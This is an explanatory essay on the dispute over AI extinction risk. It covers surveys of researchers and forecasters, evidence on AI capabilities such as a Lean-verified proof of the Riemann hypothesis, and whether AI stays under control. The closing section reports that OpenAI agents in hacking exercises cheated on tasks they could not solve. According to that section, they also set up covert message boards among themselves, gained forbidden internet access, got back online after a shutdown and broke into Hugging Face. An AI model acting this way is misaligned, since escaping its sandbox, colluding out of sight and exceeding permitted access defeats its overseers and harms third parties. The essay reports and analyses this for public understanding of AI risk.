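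Several current employees supported him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. According to NDTV, he added that the risk from present models was low. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. In a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction but saw many ways for AI to go badly.

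The critics also differed. Constantin reported that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon had not told people what to do about it, although Coxon's thread raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable. Marcus defended Coxon against false claims about his career. He thought Coxon was well placed to describe his colleagues' beliefs, but that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside his expertise.

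Three weeks later, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. He blamed badly designed sandboxes and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. Hubinger and Bengio would not find that reassuring, because one of their fears is an AI that carries out its task by means nobody intended.

Leike had resigned with a similar warning before Coxon did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Leike's 2024 post drew 6.1 million views, and attributes much of the difference in audience to growing public hostility to data centres. He also cites research on *availability cascades*, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence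 that he was right.

His colleagues' support is better evidence, because they work with models that the public has not seen. It is still limited, since people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and Hubinger did not show how he reached 10%. Lambert's friends outside the two companies describe the staff there as working with "a religious energy", and he thought such surroundings distorted people's judgement of technical progress. He accepted that Coxon was sincere. He thought complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but biological risks and AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure worth debating. He called it harmful to dismiss these just because they had not happened yet. As a supporter of open models, he felt "particularly exposed". If somebody deliberately used an open model for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, he expected governments to severely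 restrict stronger ones.

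## What studies of experts and the public show about the disagreement

Hubinger gave that estimate as someone who had chosen to work on AI safety. Surveys of thousands of other AI researchers measure how common such fears are outside that group, and several smaller studies have examined why informed people disagree.

### How likely AI researchers think extinction is

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% for two questions and 10% for the third.

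The median respondent gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI, but only a 5% chance when considering an AI catastrophe from any cause. These answers are inconsistent, because the broader event must be at least as likely as the narrower one. The gap is smaller than it looks, though. About 51% of respondents gave the narrower event a chance of 10% or more, compared with 47% for the broader one. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

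Other answers suggest that the respondents were poor forecasters. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to machines being able to do every job until 2116, although a job is little more than a collection of tasks. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz reported that only three years after the survey, the Lean community verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The 5% is therefore poor evidence of how likely extinction is, though it is good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously.

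Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply to the survey, especially as Open Philanthropy helped to pay for it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead researcher, the invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Committed campaigners therefore probably didn't produce the result, but many of the answers were first guesses. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

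A larger survey seems to contradict this one. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in mid-2024. Asked for the one thing that worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use, misinformation and lost jobs. Only 4% named concentrated power, which Howard and LeCun consider the greater danger.

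The two surveys are compatible. The 3% counts only people who put extinction first, not everyone who thinks it possible, and somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud that is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from about 4% of the people they invited, compared with 15% for Grace and colleagues.

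### Forecasters, experts and the public

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that put similar questions to AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The participants had months to persuade one another, but the superforecasters largely kept to their lower estimates.

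The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate, so their records so far do not show which group to believe. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, it might have no special skill at predicting an unprecedented event decades away.

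The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it had by then matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Expectations about AI's abilities therefore explain much of the disagreement about its danger, but not all of it, since even 2% is far above any estimate Andreessen or Delangue would accept.

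| Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power through AI, no date given | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) to 10% (rapid) |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or permanent loss of power if AI develops unimpeded | 40–60% |

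The last row, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), shows how much the choice of respondents matters. The event's organisers adapted their question from the one that gave a median of 5% among AI researchers, but people who attend an evening event about extinction risk are unlikely to be typical of the public.

The word "catastrophic" can also mislead. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI no more than a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, so the MIT panel was probably thinking of much smaller disasters.

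The public does not seem more frightened than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. If a well-funded campaign had taught people to exaggerate AI's dangers, as Sacks believes, one would expect the public's estimate to be higher than the experts'. In the British polls that O'Donovan and colleagues used for comparison, the public was less enthusiastic than researchers about AI's benefits. While 87% of researchers thought the benefits at least balanced the risks, 57% of the public did. Both groups named disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the leading harms.

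### Tool or agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind such numbers. It is based on 111 replies from the 1,090 people Field emailed, most of whom had published papers at a major machine-learning conference. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Andreessen's comparison of AI with a toaster is an extreme version of the first view.

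Many respondents shared views with both camps. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must have agreed with both.

Field also found that the least concerned people knew least about the ideas behind the warnings. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (the square of the correlation).

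Field's survey asked 111 people whether we could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Only 15% of those familiar with the term *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought so, compared with 41% of the rest. But about 25 respondents knew the term well, so 15% of them is roughly four people. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through an AI safety fellowship. They strongly rejected the idea that we could always turn off such an AI, and could account for much of the difference.

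Even a strong correlation between ignorance and scepticism would not show that ignorance causes scepticism. People who fear an AI takeover have more reason to read about it than people who find the idea absurd. LeCun, who debated the argument from instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019, knows it well and still disagrees. A sceptic could also argue that ignorance causes concern, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning.

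Field's survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts, including a warning by Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts changed respondents' opinions much. This counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument, though reading one short passage is a weak substitute for knowing a field, and a survey of this size could miss a modest effect.

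### What happens when the two sides argue

A longer exchange also did little to narrow the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

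The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI might do severe harm, since the two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as through a collapse in population or well-being.

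The exchange had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how opinion divides in the wider field. It is also weak evidence about open-model advocates, because most of its sceptics were superforecasters, while some of those advocates have spent decades building AI.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, studied the disagreement without bringing opponents together. It used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. They then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a clash that would remain if all the others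 disappeared.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements about extinction |
|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40% |
| Forecasts | 26% |
| Current facts | 19% |
| Values | 11% |

Differing definitions accounted for most of the remaining disagreement. One comparison was between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a serious failure. LeCun cites the long history of people inventing countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy replies that extinction leaves no second chance.

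The method is limited because one host chose all the guests, and people may not state their real reasons in an interview. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the models supplied. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not test whether the models correctly identified the root of each disagreement. The podcast discussions were also about risk, not about what the law should allow. People who agree on the odds of a disaster could still disagree about how much danger to accept for the sake of free access to AI.

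### Would people step in?

Two popular sceptical arguments depend on whether recovery is possible. One, which Swoboda and colleagues call the *checkpoints* argument, holds that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, because somebody must build it, supply it with chips and energy, and give it access to weapons. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.

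Swoboda and colleagues agree that decisions made before anyone builds a superintelligent AI could prevent disaster. They have less faith in later checkpoints, because such a system could earn money on financial markets and manipulate the people meant to stop it. Their reply assumes that the AI is already far more capable than people, which many sceptics dispute. Open weights pose a separate problem for the checkpoints argument, because deciding not to build or run a dangerous system works only if everyone able to do so refrains.

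The *human frailty* argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, gullible or malicious, so we should deal with those failings and not spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues answer that we may need to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. They add that if every possible accident counts as a human failing, the argument becomes true by definition and gives no guidance.

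### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Open-model advocates and many of their critics complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Ng and Howard have both said this, and Nick Clegg said while at Meta that existing problems deserved our full attention. Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the focus on extinction "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

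According to Swoboda and colleagues, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI's present harms, considers warnings of catastrophic AI risk a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Marcus similarly contrasts imagined apocalypse with real harm.

AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, makes a more detailed version of the complaint, though it says it takes long-term risks seriously. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to *longtermism*, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. On this view, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any violation of rights today if trillions of future lives count. They conclude that concerns about the far future and concerns about present rights cannot coexist fairly, because "one framework is designed to override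 the other". They also argue that companies like to discuss extinction because doing so does not threaten their present business.

This is a strong objection to calculations that include trillions of unborn people, but the case for precaution can rest on people alive today, as in the example of the safety law. Loi and colleagues' better point is that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgements rather than measured frequencies. The surveys of AI researchers support this point.

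Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the technology's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

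The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. They did not test the effect of years of exposure to such stories, or the effect on politicians, editors or donors, whose time and money are limited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics fear the warnings distract from "the discussion, research and regulation" of existing problems. Even if people can worry about many problems at once, a legislature that spends a month on one bill has less time for others.

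Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs in politics that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, and found few. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias and fraud as well as more distant dangers. Public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing about loss of control. Their examples are selective, and a co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Nobody can observe how many laws on present harms governments would have passed without the warnings.

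### The questions of fact

Some of this dispute would survive complete agreement about the facts. Bristow and colleagues observe that people who focus on present harms tend to give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens, while those who focus on extinction tend to count everyone equally, including future generations. But the choice between restricting and releasing powerful models also depends on what is true about AI:

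- **Can present methods produce AI that is dangerously capable, and how soon?** LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, while Bengio thinks a modest addition to current methods might be enough.
- **Will AI systems resist correction?** Belrose and Pope expect training to remove hidden goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not.
- **Will the first serious failure be small enough to learn from?** LeCun expects it to be, but the signers of the extinction statement feared otherwise.
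- **How much does publishing a model's weights add to what attackers can already do?** Howard expects determined attackers to get powerful models anyway, and Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable open model could help someone start a pandemic.
- **Do defenders gain as much from open models as attackers?** The answer may be different for cybersecurity and for biology.

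## Evidence on what AI can and cannot do

The house-cat claim is about current AI, so it can be checked against evidence, which is very uneven. By December 2026, AI had settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for more than a century, but robots were still far behind children at ordinary housework.

### Predictions and outcomes

In January 2022 LeCun gave Lex Fridman an example of something he thought no machine could learn from text: if you push a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn it. His prediction failed within about a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 answered such questions easily. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on images, but models trained only on text can answer the question too.

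The example directly tested LeCun's view that text leaves out what everybody knows. Either somebody had written the answer down, or models worked it out from descriptions of similar events. LeCun can still reply that answering a question about a table is easier than predicting what will happen to one in a video, and video tests support his view better.

In May 2022, Gary Marcus listed five things that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029 and offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on them. One was to convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer could check. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The prediction about proofs already looks very weak. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude, with limited human guidance, took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem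 into the proof-checking language Lean. This is only one proof, but it is among the hardest in the literature, and the work would normally have taken years. AI has made no comparable progress in cooking.

Forecasters with no stake in the dispute also expected too little of AI in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Mowshowitz shows that the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as late as July 2026 and was still 2035 just before the announcement. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05%. Superforecasters did better, giving a 10% chance that someone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the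 end of the year. That was not necessarily a bad forecast, since events with a 10% chance do happen.

Optimists have made large mistakes too, mostly about machines that move. Musk once said confidently that by 2021 Tesla's cars would reach Level 5, the ability to drive themselves anywhere a person could. Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, is still at Level 4, which limits it to certain places and conditions, according to the Telugu-language report *LeCun's Digs at Musk for Saying "Superintelligence" Has Arrived* (Andhrajyothy, 2026).

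| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with its table | Wrong |
| Pinker, 2022 | Larger models will keep failing at problems such as adding one trophy to two | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2022 | In 2029 AI will be unable to convert any published proof into checkable form | Nearly overturned |
| Marcus, 2022 | In 2029 AI will be unable to cook competently in any kitchen | Holding |
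| LeCun, 2023 | More controllable systems will replace chatbot-style models by mid-2028 | Open, but the leading systems are still language models |
| LeCun, 2024 | Human-level AI is at least a decade away | Open |
| Marcus, 2024 | Methods that allow checking will help mathematics more than other fields | Holding |
| Musk, before 2021 | Teslas will reach Level 5 by 2021 | Wrong |
| Tao, 2026 | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | 24 years too late |

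Most of LeCun's predictions that have not been disproved concern the physical world or dates still in the future. His claims about what language models could never learn have been the least accurate.

### What the Riemann proof involved

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled and proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several independently written checking programs then accepted every step. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false step.

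The second precaution exists partly because of AI. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the two programs, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people then worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit such a bug instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless somebody told it to.

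The way Alpöge and Claude divided up the proof shows where LeCun's argument about compounding errors goes wrong. It has 175,187 modules, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, so a module is about 97 lines long on average. Suppose that a model had a 99.99% chance of getting each module right at the first attempt. Without a checker, the chance of getting them all right would be

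0.9999^175,187 ≈ 1 in 40 million

Now suppose that Lean rejects each faulty module and the model tries again until one passes. The expected number of attempts is

175,187 / 0.9999 ≈ 175,205

Errors then add about 18 attempts and do not ruin the result. Even if nine attempts in ten failed, the model would need only about 1.75 million attempts. The work grows in proportion to the length of the proof, whereas the chance of success in LeCun's formula falls exponentially with length.

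These success rates are invented. A checker rejects invalid steps but does not detect valid steps that lead nowhere, so Alpöge and Claude also needed a good plan. Most kinds of writing also have no equivalent of Lean. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

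Much of the original's length was unnecessary. On 25 November a 76,000-line version appeared, less than half a percent as long, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that it too had passed his computer checks. At ten tokens a line, even this version is 760,000 tokens long, with no uncorrected errors.

### How much of the achievement was Claude's?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people had misread it. He stressed that an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone.

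Alpöge's account supports both readings. He chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." As an example, he cited a construction in the proof that depends on a chain of steps. Claude proposed a length for the chain that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. A system that only repeated what people had written would not have produced that length unless someone had already solved the problem without realizing it.

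Someone who wants to misuse AI can guide it as Alpöge did, although few people have his talent. An AI that escaped its operators would have to work without such guidance, so the proof is weaker evidence about loss of control than about misuse.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object instead that a proof should give people insight, and that one nobody understands hardly counts as a proof. The question is important for mathematicians, but it offers little comfort about safety, because an AI that reached correct conclusions by reasoning people could not follow would be harder to supervise.

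Marcus's best argument is that Claude's success depended on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics, which at least hundreds of people had built over several years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like it. He compared the result to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use to write software and draft letters. But Marcus could be right that its mathematical skill will not spread to work that nobody can check automatically.

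### Progress without a proof checker

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a good test of that possibility. They gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. People then judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's, since no program can certify that an animated advertisement is good in the way that Lean certifies a proof.

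In October 2025, the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own earlier Claude Opus 5.5. By those figures, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, for work that depends heavily on taste and appearance.

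That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answers. But Fable still failed nearly six in ten projects, and the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or handling physical objects. It covers a large share of what people do at a screen, but it does not measure the ability to run a company or a laboratory.

Anthropic also gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data on its progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

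This finding also bears on LeCun's timing. He made his forecasts for research done mainly by people, and if AI speeds up research, the same number of steps could take less time. However, METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and finding the kind of new design LeCun wants is not a well-specified task. Outsiders also cannot fully check the estimate because the published assessment omits most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

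### Driving, housework and tests built for animals

LeCun's comparison with learner drivers still holds, since no AI can yet learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can. His case is weaker on the narrower question of whether AI can drive. The robotaxi company Waymo has carried members of the public without a human driver since 2020. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, examined 56.7 million miles of such trips and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than expected of human drivers in the same places.

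Those cars are at Level 4. They work only in areas the company has prepared for, and they took more than a decade to develop. The teenager does have a head start, having spent 17 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. LeCun would agree, since his case for world models is that machines need that kind of background before they can learn a new skill quickly.

Robots have also become better at housework since LeCun said in 2023 that AI could not load a dishwasher. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model controlling robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes new to them, though the company said the model still often made mistakes. That September the robot maker Figure published a video of a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher. Such a video shows that a robot can do a task once in a kitchen its makers chose, but not how often it fails.

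In November 2026, LeCun said that robots did not come close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without any training for the task, and suggested that they also compared poorly with cats. Musk had predicted in January that robots would outnumber people by 2030, but Andhrajyothy reports that he recently accepted that production of Tesla's Optimus robots would be slow because of unsolved problems with safety, design and durability.

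Researchers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested models' understanding of objects more directly in *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They made pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen or passing through something solid. In complex scenes, most models tested did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while people were right almost every time. This is the best evidence that a model can answer LeCun's question about the table without having a reliable sense of how objects behave. However, the study is 18 months old, and companies have since released several generations of models.

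The Animal-AI environment comes closest to testing AI and cats on the same tasks. Players search for food in a simulated 3D arena, in tasks modeled on laboratory experiments with animals. They may have to go around a transparent barrier or remember where a reward rolled out of sight. In 2022, Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI programs built for an earlier competition. The two groups were about equally good at simple navigation and both did badly at using tools, but the children did much better when they had to take a detour or keep track of something hidden.

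Those programs were not language models. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, let language models that could interpret images control the player without extra training. The models completed some of the tasks, including simple ones that involved judging distance, but they too did worse than children.

The result favours LeCun, but less than it may seem. The models date from 2024, before the sharp improvement of the past year. Children also set a higher standard than cats, so a model that scores below a six-year-old might still match a cat. The models also had to steer using a series of still pictures, a disadvantage that has little to do with understanding. The fairest test of the house-cat claim would be to repeat the tests with a 2026 model and compare its scores with those of cats on equivalent tasks.

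### "Superintelligence is arriving"

Two men who have led AI research at Meta drew opposite conclusions from the Riemann proof. Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, wrote on X on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving". He thought models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of an AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

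Wang criticised people in the industry who treated superintelligence as inevitable, and he later said that the path he had described could be avoided. His employer expected to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, so he had a reason to make AI sound powerful but little reason to make it sound uncontrollable.

Musk had also welcomed the proof as the arrival of superintelligence, and LeCun replied mockingly that he had just learned that we have superintelligence but still no Level 5 cars. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, contrasted LeCun's reply with Wang's post and summarised the reply as "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence).

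The joke is a fair reply to Musk, who announced that superintelligence was already here. If superintelligence means surpassing people at everything, a system that cannot drive everywhere people can does not qualify. The joke is a weaker reply to Wang, who was talking about a future system and mainly about its ability to do AI research, which requires no driving. Such a proof is also consistent with what LeCun had said in July. Dina reported him saying then that language models handle sequences of symbols well, and a Lean proof is a very long sequence of symbols.

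Yudkowsky took the announcement to show something between a general superintelligence and a special-purpose trick. He wrote that the methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes building better AI. He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but shows that the process works. Marcus agrees that testing made the difference, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much of the dangerous work can be tested. Much of AI research seems to be testable, as Yudkowsky suggests, since researchers can check whether code runs and whether a new training method raises a model's score. Williams thinks AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding.

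### Does a catastrophe require a body?

Both sides can therefore be right about what AI can do now and still disagree about the danger. The house-cat claim is reassuring only if an AI system would need something like a cat's grasp of the physical world to cause a catastrophe.

An AI does not need a body to attack computers, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Other attacks require physical work at some point. Wang called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis, but the main obstacle for most countries is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large factories to make, rather than doing the calculations. Where materials and manual skill are the main obstacle, superhuman mathematics adds less to the danger. When a person misuses an AI, however, that person can do the physical work.

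An AI that escaped human control and tried to keep running would need people to repair power stations and replace broken chips until robots could do it. Killing everyone before then would shut it down too. This is the best form of LeCun's argument, but it counts more against extinction in the next few years than against other disasters. An AI could leave people alive and get them to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. It might also help to design better robots, if Wang is right about research.

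Persuasion is one of the abilities this would require. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to language models about political issues. The models changed people's opinions, and training them to be persuasive made them more effective but less accurate. However, changing someone's view of a tax policy is much easier than getting a technician to break the law.

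LeCun would have to show two things to justify his lack of concern. The first is that planning in general, not only movement, requires an understanding of the physical world. This view implies that systems based on language models will keep failing at long projects where circumstances change and nobody tells them whether their work is correct, however well they do at mathematics. The second is that automated research cannot fix this weakness before the necessary safety work is finished. Fable's score on the *Remote Labor Index* is evidence against his view, although the projects it covers are short compared with running an organisation.

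People who warn of catastrophe would have to show that skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to long, untidy projects. They would also need evidence that an AI could get physical work done through people who had not been told its purpose, while others tried to stop it. If an AI planned and ran months of successful laboratory work through hired technicians, with no scientist directing it, LeCun could still point out that it could not drive a car, but that would no longer be a reason to feel safe.

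## Evidence on whether AI stays under control

An AI agent can act against its developer's wishes long before it can run a laboratory or a company. In July 2026, OpenAI models left the company's isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", while LeCun saw nothing in it to worry about.

### What happened in July 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each one, an AI agent had to break into a practice program through a specific flaw and retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had left off several of its usual safeguards to see how much the models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,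 which was already on sale.

No model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, then a way onto the internet, and finally attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold useful information about the test. The technical report by OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
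|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI shuts down the affected service, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back online |
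| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
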